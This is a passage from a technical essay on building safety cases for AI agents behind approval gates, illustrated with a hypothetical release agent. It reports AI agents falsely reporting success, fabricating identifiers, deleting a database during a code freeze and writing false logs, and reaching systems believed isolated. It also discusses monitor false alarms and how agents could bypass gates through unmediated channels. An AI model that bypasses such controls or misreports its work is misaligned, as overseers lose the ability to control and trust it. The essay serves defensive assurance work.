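(0.1 × 0.864) / (0.1 × 0.864 + 0.9) ≈ 8.8%,

so the approval has achieved very little. A reviewer who caught 90% would reduce the share to about 1.1%. The developer can measure this by occasionally including a sequence known to be unsafe. Uninterrupted approvals are no substitute, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that they may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

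People may do better when they review a whole sequence in advance. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users probably reject some plans over taste or efficiency, and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans they miss. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with repeated individual requests.

### Expiry and changes that void an approval

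An approval depends on conditions that can change, so it should record them and lapse when they no longer hold. EffectMatch ties each approval to its source, the task's current state, the plan revision, the policy in force and an expiry time. If the application approves a payment and someone then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer works. Each approval also covers only one execution. When Zhang and colleagues removed that limit, replaying an old approval produced a duplicate effect in all 20 trials.

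A developer who approves a set of sequences for repeated use needs a longer-lasting approval, with a list of changes that would void it. For the release agent, the list might include these:

| Change | Why the old approval may be wrong | How the gate can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool has a new version or description | the same request may do something else | compare a digital fingerprint of the tool with the approved one |
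| The database has a new structure | a rollback may corrupt records | check the structure's version number |
| The review policy changes | a log entry may no longer mean a competent review | check the policy's version number |
| Another agent can release code | runs may interleave | check the list of accounts with release rights |
| The traffic limit or busiest hour changes | a release may overload the servers | compare current settings with the recorded ones |

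A new model belongs on the list only if the developer has met the loose reading of soundness but not the strict one, because the loose reading depends on how the model chooses among approved sequences.

The gate has to make these checks as late as possible because conditions can change between approval and execution. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, someone changed the database's permissions after EffectMatch had checked them. A second check just before saving caught the change in all 20 trials, whereas the action went ahead in all 20 trials without that check.

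An expiry date covers changes that nobody put on the list or that the gate can't detect. If such changes occur at random, on average once a year, the probability that at least one has happened after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*), or about 8% after 30 days and 63% after a year. The developer can choose the expiry period according to how much damage an outdated approval could do.

Shorter approval periods mean more reviews, and Anthropic's testers became less careful as requests accumulated. A renewal that lists only what has changed takes less time to read, but the reviewer may miss how a change affects an unchanged part of the sequence.

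## Mediation: whether every effect passes the gate

An approval limits only the actions that reach the gate, and only if the gate applies it correctly. Computer-security researchers have studied both conditions since the early 1970s, when they wanted people with different clearances to share one military computer. James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force described a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource such as a file. It has to meet three requirements:

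- programs must invoke it every time they use the resource;
- nobody can tamper with it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The premise of complete mediation is that the agent's gate is "always invoked". Tamper resistance and small size support the enforcement premise, because a gate that the agent can alter or that is too large for anyone to check might execute unapproved actions. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) adopt complete mediation as a design principle for agents. A safety case also needs evidence that the developer has followed this principle.

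### An inventory of channels

The developer can start by listing every channel through which the agent could change something, including channels it was never meant to use. For the release agent, the list might begin like this:

| Channel | What the agent could do | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Release tool | any of its four actions | send every call through the gate |
| Traffic router's settings | route traffic directly | accept changes only from the gate |
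| Command line on the build server | run any program the server's account can run | remove it, or cut the server off from the router |
| Messages to engineers | ask someone to release a version | have the router reject unreviewed versions from anyone |
| Other agents | ask one with wider permissions to act | put those agents behind the same gate |
| Scheduled jobs | cause effects after the run has ended | check each job when the agent creates it |

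A permitted tool call can also have effects that the gate never receives as separate actions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes a skill (a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load) that fetches and summarises web pages. The skill declared that it would access the network and read files, but an analysis of its script found that it also wrote files to a cache. That write was harmless, but a gate that checked only the request to run the skill would also have missed a harmful write.

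In 2026, AI agents reached external systems from tests their developers had believed were isolated. A system diagram in which every arrow passes through the gate is therefore weak evidence that no other route exists.

### Credentials that only the gate holds

An inventory of the agent's channels may miss one, so the developer can also work backwards from each protected resource and list everyone who can change it. If the traffic router accepts changes only from the gate's account, and the agent never holds that account's key, a forgotten network connection to the router does no harm because the router rejects the agent's requests. The developer must still show that the key hasn't leaked and that the router has no other way to accept changes, but both claims are much narrower than "the agent has no other route".

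Many organisations give agents far more access than this. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for gates, describes a calendar tool with administrator rights over a company's entire Google Workspace. An agent that misused the tool could also reach the company's email and files. The specification recommends issuing a narrow credential for each action instead.

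*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that sits between agents and the resources they use. The developer sets the credentials and network addresses in advance. The agent can choose a registered service by name, but can't supply its own address or credentials. An agent can also load skills, write new tools and start other agents, but none of these automatically gives it more authority over existing resources.

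The gate needs the same protection as the resources. Errico treats the model, the software that runs it, its memory and everything it reads as untrusted, so none of them should be able to change the gate's code, rules or keys. The release agent needs particular care because an approved release could replace the gate if the gate were part of the website's code.

### The size of the trusted part

The developer can test all 40 cases of the release agent's state machine, but the gate also has to intercept requests, store the current state, hold the credentials and call the router. Metere points out that Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, has a formally verified evaluator. The proof covers only Cedar's decisions on the requests it receives, so it doesn't rule out actions that are never submitted to Cedar.

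The trusted part of Agent libOS is large. It includes the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system and the components that connect it to outside services. Zhang links 149 properties the system should preserve to a suite of 8,903 automated tests, but the system is much too large for one reviewer to read and fully understand. A developer who needs stronger evidence could put the decisions and credentials in a small separate component and assume that everything else may fail.

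### From the request to the action

The gate checks a description of an action, so a wrong or incomplete description can lead to a wrong decision. According to *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, publishing data outside a company can appear as a shell command in one system, a tool call in another and a step in a hosted session in a third. The gate has to treat all three as the same action. It also has to keep details such as whose account the agent is using and who can see the destination. When the paper's test system ignored these details, the share of cases it handled correctly fell from 100% to 87.5% (84 of 96). The test cases are not public, so outsiders can't check how realistic they are.

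Shell commands are especially hard to describe accurately. Zhang's example is Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code. Git has many options, and its configuration can make an ordinary-looking command start other programs or contact other servers. A gate that only searches the command's text for forbidden words may therefore approve a command that does something quite different from what its text suggests.

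Agent libOS instead offers the agent a fixed list of Git operations with defined arguments. It builds the command itself and disables Git features that would start other programs. It refuses to run the command if the configuration still calls for certain outside programs. As Zhang acknowledges, this doesn't help if the agent also has permission to run arbitrary programs, since one of them could call Git directly.

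The release agent's translation problem is simpler. "4.2" is a label, and a programmer might attach it to different code after the review, so the gate should look up the reviewed code's digital fingerprint and have the router serve the code that matches it.

### Between the check and the effect

Like EffectMatch, Agent libOS repeats its checks immediately before sending an action. For Git, the agent must first read the repository's state, and it receives a token that summarises the current code, settings and files. Before changing anything, Agent libOS locks the repository and recomputes the token. If the token has changed, the operation doesn't start.

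When someone else controls the target, a small gap remains between the last check and the effect. The target can close this gap by doing the check itself. For example, the router could support the instruction "serve 4.2 if 4.1 is still live", which it would reject if another version had replaced 4.1.

A lost reply causes a different problem. Suppose the gate sends the router a command to switch traffic to 4.2, but the connection fails before the router replies. The gate can't determine whether its state machine should be in Reviewed or Live. If it stays in Reviewed and 4.2 is live, it will refuse a rollback that users may need. If it moves to Live and 4.1 is still serving users, it may allow a rollback from 4.1 to an even older version. Because the gate can't determine which actions were executed, it can no longer guarantee that they form an approved prefix.

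Agent libOS records each action before sending it, then marks the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. After a crash, it doesn't automatically repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. It can request a receipt from the outside service if the developer has set this up. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and the system can flag the task for a person. Zhang tested crashes at six points in this procedure, and in each test Agent libOS sent each action no more than once.

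### Where the gate can sit

Errico compares four positions for a gate:

| Position | What reaches the gate | What it leaves unobserved | Resistance to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool protocol (a gateway between the agent and its tools) | structured requests with tool names and arguments | direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands | high |
| Software library inside the agent's program | calls from connected code, the user's request and the model's reasoning | calls from code that nobody connected | medium |
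| Operating system | low-level operations, such as opening a file or a network connection | the purpose of an operation and the content of encrypted traffic | very high |
| Vendor's service | whatever the vendor passes on | whatever the vendor leaves out | depends on the vendor |

The ratings are Errico's judgements, and the specification reports no tests of them.

A gate in the operating system can't enforce the release rule on its own, because recording a review and routing traffic may both appear at that level as encrypted messages to a server. But the operating system can enforce a simpler rule, that the agent's program may connect only to the gateway. The gateway can then interpret the requests, and the agent can't use the network to bypass it. Errico recommends combining positions in this way, with the operating system as a backstop.

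Another drawback of the gateway, according to Errico, is that it receives little of the user's original request or the model's reasoning. This matters if the gate has to judge whether an action fits the user's intentions, but much less for an approved set, which depends on the actions and a few recorded facts.

A company that uses a hosted agent such as ChatGPT may control neither the network nor the agent's code. The vendor then has to check each action against the customer's rules and wait for a decision before executing it. The customer can't see whether the vendor does this for every action, so any claim of complete mediation depends on the vendor's assurances, preferably backed by an independent audit.

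### Checks before the effect and records after it

A log entry marked "approved" might mean that the gate held the action until someone approved it, or that someone reviewed a report of it the next day. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* separates four classes of approval, which support different claims in a safety case:

| Class | Meaning | Use in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-execution gate | the system could stop the action before any effect | supports enforcement |
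| Delegated runtime control | another component enforced the decision | supports enforcement if there is evidence about that component |
| Runtime controlled | the action ran without a firm check beforehand | shows only what ran |
| Observe only | the record arrived after the action ran or the agent abandoned it | helps investigators afterwards |

The release agent's developer should state the class of every channel in the inventory. A channel in either of the last two classes is outside the gate, even if its records are complete.

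The paper rates interception as "strong" for a library inside the agent's program and "moderate" for a gateway, which reverses Errico's order. The two rankings measure different things, since a library can intervene at more points in a run but a gateway on a controlled network is harder to bypass. Complete mediation depends more on resistance to bypass.

Records may also be incomplete. The paper's tests replayed 24 templates on four types of system, including one that only reports actions afterwards. Overall, the expected records were only 51.6% complete. A company that runs several kinds of agent can't assume they all leave equally good evidence.

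### Agent libOS on its own tests

Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 tasks involving files, shell commands, Git, other agents and outside services. A fixed script chose the actions, with no language model involved, and each task listed its allowed and forbidden effects. Zhang also ran the tasks on versions of the system with parts removed and on simpler designs.

| Configuration | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorised effects among all effects |
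|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval checks | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |
| Without separation between agents' data | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Without limits on what a new agent inherits | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| Simple wrapper around the tools | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |

The complete system also finished all 33 tasks and refused none of the 119 permitted attempts, so it didn't pass by blocking everything. The 119 effects in the table took place, so the figure isn't a count of attacks that Agent libOS stopped.

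The tests caught the removal of two safeguards. Removing the approval checks, however, made one task fail its success criteria but changed no safety result. Other safeguards may have covered for the missing checks, or the tests may contain no case where approval alone prevents a forbidden effect. In either case, the clean safety result is weak evidence that the approval checks work.

The result supports the claim that this version of Agent libOS handles these cases as its designer intended. But Zhang both designed the system and defined the tasks and forbidden effects, so a hazard missing from the design is probably missing from the tests too. The tests also provide almost no evidence of complete mediation, because the system can't observe effects from code that bypasses it.

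Zhang also ran 12 tests with a real language model, three in each of four workflows, and all were safe. Even if the runs were independent and typical of real use, the calculation used for Huang's 114 tasks would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of unsafe runs is below about 22%.

### A proof that assumes mediation

Metere aims to prove that an agent using a skill stays within the capabilities the skill declares. The method analyses the skill's scripts, makes the gate reject calls to undeclared capabilities, and searches for sequences of calls whose effects would not match the log. The proof assumes that the surrounding software intercepts every tool call, so a developer can't use it as evidence of complete mediation.

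Metere names three problems that remain even if the proof succeeds:

- The agent can reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message, without calling a tool.
- The world can change between approval and execution.
- Someone can pressure or trick a person into approving an action.

Metere also calculates that an agent can leak at most log₂(*d* + 1) bits per call, where *d* is the number of declared capabilities (about 1.6 bits for two capabilities). This counts only which capability the agent uses. The text of a permitted email can carry far more information, so the figure isn't a safe limit on leaks.

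The default software guarantees less than the proof. The proof requires an analysis that misses no effects, but the software looks for known patterns in a script's text and may miss an effect written in an unusual way. The software also tries every possible sequence up to a chosen length. Ten capabilities and eight calls give 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million, and this is the largest case Metere describes as small enough to search completely. Metere says a session typically needs checking over about 100 calls. A developer who cites such a proof should state which analysis and sequence length it used.

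### The gate's log as evidence

Metere's method relies on every effect having an approved entry in the log and every entry for an executed action having an effect. The release agent's developer could check this by comparing the gate's log with the router's own history. A traffic change that appears only in the router's history bypassed the gate. The comparison therefore tests complete mediation directly, but only after the fact and only for resources that keep their own records.

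The log also needs protection against later changes. Ng and colleagues use a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and the fingerprint of entry *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *e*ᵢ is the entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the developer should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the team. Zhang acknowledges that an administrator with direct access to Agent libOS's database can alter its records.

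A gate can make correct decisions and still leave poor evidence. When *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* removed its protections for record integrity, the gate's decisions were as accurate as before, but the share of actions with a complete proof record fell from 100% to 70.8%.

Even an unaltered log is of little use if it only records the agent's own claims. Ng and colleagues call evidence "hard" if a fixed program can check it without trusting what the model wrote, and "soft" otherwise. For example, the release agent writing "review passed" is soft evidence, while a result signed by the review system is hard evidence.

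Ng and colleagues support this distinction with an audit of 32 public cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system falsely reported success. The system had made something up in 13 cases and produced a broken result in eight. The rest involved harmful side effects, partly finished work or exploitation of the task's scoring. In one incident they describe, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze and produced false logs. For each case, they identified the smallest piece of evidence that would have exposed the false report. This was a captured log in eight cases, a check of the cited source in another eight, and a test run in seven.

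The audit shows why the gate should record the router's response and not the agent's account of it. It doesn't show how often agents make false reports, because Ng and colleagues chose known failures and judged them with hindsight. They also examined 12 agent systems and found that 11 capture tool output, but only two, one of them a benchmark, document a requirement to check evidence before accepting a task as complete. They accept that such a check comes too late for a destructive action, which needs a gate beforehand.

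For each proposed action, the release agent's log should contain:

- the request as the agent sent it and the action the gate derived from it;
- the versions of the gate and the approved set;
- the state before and after the decision;
- the decision, including any refusal;
- the router's response, or "unknown" if none arrived.

If the log doesn't record refusals and unknown outcomes, a gap could mean that the gate refused an action, that the gate crashed, or that the agent never proposed anything.

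## Completeness and coverage of the approved set

A gate's log can show that every executed action continued an approved sequence, but it can't show that the approved set was the right one. A developer may describe the set as "complete", which can mean three things:

| Complete in respect of | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Has the developer identified every way the agent's actions could cause harm? | an approved sequence may be dangerous, and the gate executes it |
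| Operating conditions | Has the developer analysed every situation the agent will work in? | a sequence may be safe in the analysed situations and harmful in another, and the gate executes it |
| Tasks | Does the set contain the sequences that the tasks need? | the gate refuses a useful sequence, and the task stays unfinished |

For the release agent, a missing hazard might be that a new version emails every customer a second copy of an old invoice. A missing condition might be the presence of a second data centre, if every analysis assumed there was only one. A missing sequence might be the one for releasing two versions together when the website and its payment service have to change at the same time.

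A missing sequence does no direct harm because the gate refuses the action, although the refusal can leave something important undone. A missing hazard or condition undermines soundness, and therefore the safety claim. It is also harder to notice, because a dangerous approved sequence produces an ordinary log entry, while a missing sequence produces a refusal. Measuring structural coverage of the gate's code, as aviation engineers do, does not answer any of the three questions.

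### Burton's assurance gaps and causal models

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) ask what prevents engineers from assuring autonomous AI systems to the same standard as conventional safety-critical ones. They trace the gaps in assurance to uncertainty in the assurance argument and analyse its sources. They also identify extensions to conventional methods, but expect these to reduce the gaps only partly, even in combination.

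The release agent's developer may not know how the payment provider treats a repeated request, how much traffic a news story could bring, or whether two reviewers mean the same thing by "passed". Further tests of the gate would not resolve these uncertainties, because they concern the world in which the approved sequences run.

Burton's group at York also works on causal models, which represent what affects what in a system's environment. Here is a small one for the release agent:

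```
heavy traffic --> slow replies --> browser repeats the payment --+

|--> customer pays twice
new version has no check for repeated payments ------------------+
```

In the hazard analysis, such a model shows that a double charge needs both a repeated payment and a version without the check, so preventing either one is enough. It also reduces the number of conditions to analyse. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but if only three of them can affect double charges, the developer has eight to examine for that hazard. During operation, a monitor can measure the model's variables, so the gate could refuse a release while replies are slow.

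All of this depends on the model containing every relevant causal link. Suppose a nightly backup also slows the replies. A developer whose model includes only heavy traffic might schedule releases for 3 a.m. to avoid the hazard, just when the backup causes it. The University of York raises this problem for AI systems that rely on an internal model of the world, asking how anyone can know that the model represents the causal relationships and operational limits on which the safety claims depend. Drawing a causal model makes the developer's assumptions easier to challenge, but it doesn't ensure that they are complete.

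### Unknown unsafe scenarios

When an approved sequence is unsafe, the gate works as specified but the specification is wrong. The car industry has a separate standard for this kind of problem. The older ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor, and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 deals with cars that do what their designers specified and still cause harm. Its draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a car that can't handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out.

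The draft separates known hazardous scenarios (Area 2) from unknown ones (Area 3). Once engineers discover an unknown scenario, they can test it and change the design. For scenarios nobody has thought of, they have to estimate how likely the car is to meet one. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the resulting aim as proof that the car behaves safely in known scenarios, together with a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones. The published edition, ISO (2022), has a separate clause on the remaining risk from unknown scenarios.

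A safety case for an agent could make the same two claims. The developer would show that each approved sequence is safe in every known scenario, and separately estimate how often the agent meets a scenario that the analysis missed. The second claim is harder to support for an agent than for a car. Carmakers can derive an acceptable accident rate from traffic statistics, but comparable statistics for software releases by agents hardly exist. Like the aviation rules on failure probabilities, the standard excludes deliberate attacks, whose frequency can't be estimated from ordinary use.

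### Why no test proves a hazard list complete

A test runs the agent in a particular situation and checks for particular kinds of harm. If the release agent's tests check only for unreviewed code and double charges, a run that sends every customer an unwanted email still passes. Running the tests more times wouldn't change that, because someone first has to recognise the email as a harm.

Even for a recognised harm, tests sample only some of the possible situations. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) discusses this problem for fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find security flaws. A fuzzer that has run for a year without finding a flaw hasn't shown that none exists. Böhme proposes estimating the probability that the next input will reveal something new. This gives a statistical bound on what remains, but only for flaws the fuzzer can detect and inputs of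 the kind it generates.

### What raises confidence in the list

Two teams can analyse the same approved set without seeing each other's work. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it finds hazards in general at that rate, its 15 are 60% of the total, which is therefore about

20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

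Together the teams found 23 hazards, so about two are probably missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It is valid only if the teams work independently and every hazard is about equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. If all 15 of the second team's hazards had been on the first team's list, the formula would give a total of 20, which would imply that none were missing. The developer should therefore choose teams with different methods and backgrounds, such as one that uses STPA and one that attacks systems professionally.

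Reviewers can also search for defeaters of the list itself by trying to write, for each approved sequence, a plausible story in which every action succeeds and someone is still worse off. This works better for some systems than for others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies one method to a coding agent that schemes against its developer and to a future superintelligence, and the ways the coding agent could cause harm were easier to list and mitigate. An agent with four actions on one website should be easier still. The paper also recommends combining different arguments for the same claim so that the case depends on fewer assumptions. For example, a router that rejects unreviewed versions protects the public from some sequences whose dangers the hazard analysis missed.

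After each incident or near miss, the developer should record whether the hazard was already on the list, to see how well the list has worked in practice. If 6 of the last 30 involved hazards that weren't on the list, it covered only 80% of what happened, and the analysis needs more work. The 2021 ISO draft likewise includes monitoring of incidents in the field. But the records leave out rare disasters that haven't happened yet, and there may be few recorded incidents only because nobody noticed the others.

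### Estimating the missing sequences

The third kind of completeness is easier to measure. Suppose the developer gives the release agent more tools, for instance to restart servers and clear caches, and records 1,000 runs on a private copy of the website. The runs used 80 different sequences, 40 of which appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of code-breaking in the Second World War, gives the probability that the next run will need a sequence that hasn't appeared before:

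*P*(new) ≈ *n*₁ / *n* = 40 / 1,000 = 4%,

where *n*₁ is the number of sequences seen exactly once and *n* is the number of runs. If the developer approves all 80 sequences, the gate should refuse something in about 4% of runs. At 50 runs a day, that is about two a day.

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, explain why the formula works. If you set aside one of the 1,000 runs, its sequence is missing from the other 999 exactly when it appeared only once in the full sample. Repeating this for every run gives 40 runs whose sequences would have been new, or 4%.

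The estimate is fairly rough. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a bound by the statistician Herbert Robbins, under which the root-mean-square error (a typical error size that gives large misses extra weight) is at most 1/√*n* for *n* runs. For 1,000 runs that is about 3.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller, but a developer who needs to guarantee refusals in fewer than 5% of runs should collect more data. With 10,000 runs, the bound falls to one percentage point.

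The estimate also depends on which sequences count as the same. If the developer treats "release 4.2" and "release 4.3" as different, almost every run is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If all versions count as *v*, as in the approved set, routine releases match. The developer should use the gate's rule to decide whether two actions are the same.

The recordings must also include complete runs, because a gate in live use refuses the first unapproved action and its log doesn't show how the run would have continued. A new sequence isn't always necessary, since an approved one may have achieved the same result, so the 4% estimates only how often this agent will try a new sequence.

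### When the estimate fails

The Good–Turing estimate requires the runs to be independent draws from a fixed mix of tasks. A sample taken during a quiet month may contain no emergency repairs, and 1,000 runs for one team may not resemble another team's work. Agents can also drift as their memories and workflows change. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 that dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 on behaviour.

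Böhme faced a related problem because modern fuzzers choose new inputs based on what earlier ones revealed. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates still became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. An agent that remembers earlier refusals may also choose its next steps differently, but those results don't establish that the estimate would remain accurate for such an agent.

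A new model may solve the same tasks by other routes, so the old 4% doesn't apply to it, and the developer has to record new runs. An adversary who can write text that the agent reads may induce an unapproved sequence every time, raising the refusal rate in the affected runs to 100%. The gate still refuses those sequences, so the attack makes the agent less useful but doesn't defeat the approved set. But if a developer used the formula to estimate how often an unlisted hazard will appear, an adversary could make the true rate far higher than the estimate, and the gate might execute the harmful sequence.

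Chatterjee and colleagues also warn against forecasting too far ahead. The estimate applies to the next run. It is reasonable to extend it to about four new sequences in the next 100 runs, but forecasts for a period as long as the original sample, or longer, become very sensitive to small changes in the counts.

### Narrow and broad sets

A developer could approve fewer than all 80 sequences. Suppose ten common ones account for 850 of the 1,000 runs and 30 others for 110, and that 15 of those 30 appeared exactly twice. An extension of the formula estimates the probability that the next run will use a sequence seen exactly once so far:

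2 × *n*₂ / *n* = 2 × 15 / 1,000 = 3%,

where *n*₂ is the number of sequences seen exactly twice. A developer who leaves out the sequences seen only once should therefore expect refusals in about 4% + 3% = 7% of runs.

Each approval may also be wrong. The last column uses an assumed error rate of 1% per approval, with errors independent across sequences.

| Approved sequences | Number to review | Runs with a refusal | Chance that at least one approved sequence is unsafe |
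|---|---|---|---|
| The ten most common | 10 | about 15% | 10% |
| All seen at least twice | 40 | about 7% | 33% |
| All seen at least once | 80 | about 4% | 55% |

On the strict reading of soundness, a single unsafe sequence in the approved set makes the premise false, however rarely the agent uses it. In this example, increasing the approved sequences from 40 to 80 avoids refusals in only 3% of runs but raises the chance that at least one approved sequence is unsafe from a third to more than a half. The developer might do better to pass the rare tasks to a person.

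But if a narrow set makes the agent stop several times a day, the people who depend on it will ask for a way around the gate, and a tired reviewer may grant a broad exception. Many Claude Code users, for example, had approved any program in a language such as Python to avoid repeated requests. A small approved set with an informal override can be less safe than a larger set without one.

Current measurements suggest that refusals of harmless work are common. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors, applied to recorded runs, caught most attacks but also raised an alarm in 29.3% of benign runs. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack and the monitors caught 95% of attacks, only about 0.3% of the alarms would be real. People will probably start to ignore the alarms once they learn that nearly all of them are false. A judge model in Ray's tests was more restrictive,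 blocking 78% of calls.

These rates come from benchmarks and depend on the rules. Such tests take little effort when large collections of recordings are available. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, there are about 36,700 published recordings of runs from AgentDojo and 483 of attacks from STAC, another benchmark. A developer can also replay their own recorded runs to see which harmless sequences a proposed set would block, if the recordings include the history that the rules check.

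Some refusals come from checks that reject an approved action if anything has changed since approval. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* uses pairs of scenarios to separate changes that invalidate an action from changes that don't. For example, a new colour scheme on the website shouldn't void an approved rollback, but a new database structure might. A gate that checks only the facts an approval depends on can refuse less often without approving anything new.

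### Blocking unsafe actions and finishing tasks

In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues highlight a gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. The evidence for this gap comes from one study. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on airline and retail customer service tasks, for 2,970 runs in all. In some runs the agent acted directly, and in others a verifier checked each action first and sent rejected ones back for revision.

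The headline interception rate, 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, applies to one model on the retail tasks. The table compares agents that acted directly with agents whose verifier had the company's policy rules.

| Model and tasks | Tasks completed, direct | Tasks completed, with verifier | Completed safely, direct | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
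| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Almost no task was completed safely even without a verifier, so blocking actions didn't cause the low rate of safe completion, but it didn't raise the rate much either. The models were also weak at the tasks, and more capable models might recover better from a refusal.

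The main violation was the use of invented customer details. In one retail run, a customer declined to share personal information and asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted these details and gave the agent access to an account. Sah and colleagues found in an audit that 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs contained made-up or unsupported identifiers. A 94.1% interception rate is hard to reconcile with this unless the verifier failed to recognise most of these identifiers as violations. The verifier was the same language model as the agent with different instructions, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that such a verifier struggles to tell where an identifier came from.

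This is an unidentified hazard for an approved set. A set that allows "look up the customer, then change the order" would have allowed the lookup of John Doe. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that accepts an identifier only if it appeared earlier in the session's retrieved data. A developer would also need a rule for details that the customer supplies, since those don't come from the company's database.

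Rejections alone reduced task completion only slightly. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks in runs with no errors or rejections, 18.7% in runs with only rejections, and 7.7% in runs with both a rejection and a technical error, such as a badly formed request. These figures include unsafe completions, and harder tasks may lead to more rejections. The verified agents also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which raises the cost of each run.

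Dantas and colleagues suggest that refusals might do more damage in longer tasks because a model may have met few of them in training. Each refusal then puts the model in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes, and those mistakes lead to further unfamiliar situations. In theory, the number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. They call this a hypothesis, and none of the studies they reviewed tests it. They also note that nobody has replicated the original study's exact figures.

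### A rule for widening the set

A developer will eventually need to add sequences, so the safety case can state in advance which additions are possible and what evidence each one needs. There is a precedent for this in medical regulation. Mirto and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will validate them, and can then make those changes without a new application.

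Let *A* be the current approved set, *B* the proposed additions and *C* the conditions stated in the safety case. The existing evidence for *A* remains valid if the developer can show two things:

1. Every sequence in *B*, and every prefix of one, is acceptably safe in *C*.
2. *C* still holds after any sequence in *B*, or any prefix of one, has run.

The second requirement is easy to forget. A new sequence that reorganises the customer database may be harmless by itself but make an already approved rollback unsafe. If runs can overlap, the developer also has to check how the new sequences interleave with the old ones.

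In a state machine, *B* can be much larger than it looks. An arrow from Live back to Selected would let the agent release a second version in the same run, and then any number of further versions, because it could repeat the loop indefinitely. The reviewer therefore has to examine every new path, not just the new arrow. A limit of two releases per run would keep the addition close to what the developer intended.

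The release agent's safety case could divide changes as follows:

| Change | Evidence needed before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Remove a sequence or lower a limit | a check that the change doesn't remove a way to recover, such as a rollback |
| Add a sequence of existing actions with the same permitted arguments | both requirements above, and a trial on a private copy |
| Allow new arguments, such as a larger payment | a new hazard analysis of every sequence that uses the action |
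| Add a tool, an account or a password | a revised safety case, including a new inventory of channels |

Requests to add sequences to the approved set should start from the refusal log. Someone has to decide whether each refused run needed a new sequence, could have used an approved one, or resulted from an attack. Only runs that needed a new sequence justify an addition. Frequent refusals alone aren't a good reason to add a sequence, because an attacker or a badly designed model can produce the same refusal hundreds of times.

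The person who wants an addition to the approved set shouldn't be the one who approves it. Each version of the set needs its own number and a record of the evidence for it, so that the developer can return to the previous version if an addition causes trouble. If a task can't wait for this process, an authorized person can carry out the missing step through an account that the agent can't use. The approved set stays unchanged, and the developer can assess the new sequence later, when no outage is in progress.

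## Residual risk under enforcement

If all five premises hold throughout a run of the release agent, the run is acceptably safe. A harmful run therefore requires at least one premise to fail. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

*P*(harmful run) ≤ *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + *P*₄ + *P*₅,

where each term is the probability that one premise fails during a run. This is true however the failures are related. If "acceptably safe" allows a small risk ε even when every premise holds, the developer has to add ε too.

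The figures below are invented to show how the sum behaves.

| Premise | What goes wrong in the run | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | the agent executes an approved sequence that is unsafe | 0.001 |
| Enforcement | the gate executes an unapproved action | 0.000001 |
| Complete mediation | the agent causes an effect without the gate | 0.00001 |
| Matching conditions | conditions have changed since the approval | 0.0005 |
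| Safe refusal | a refusal leads to harm | 0.0002 |
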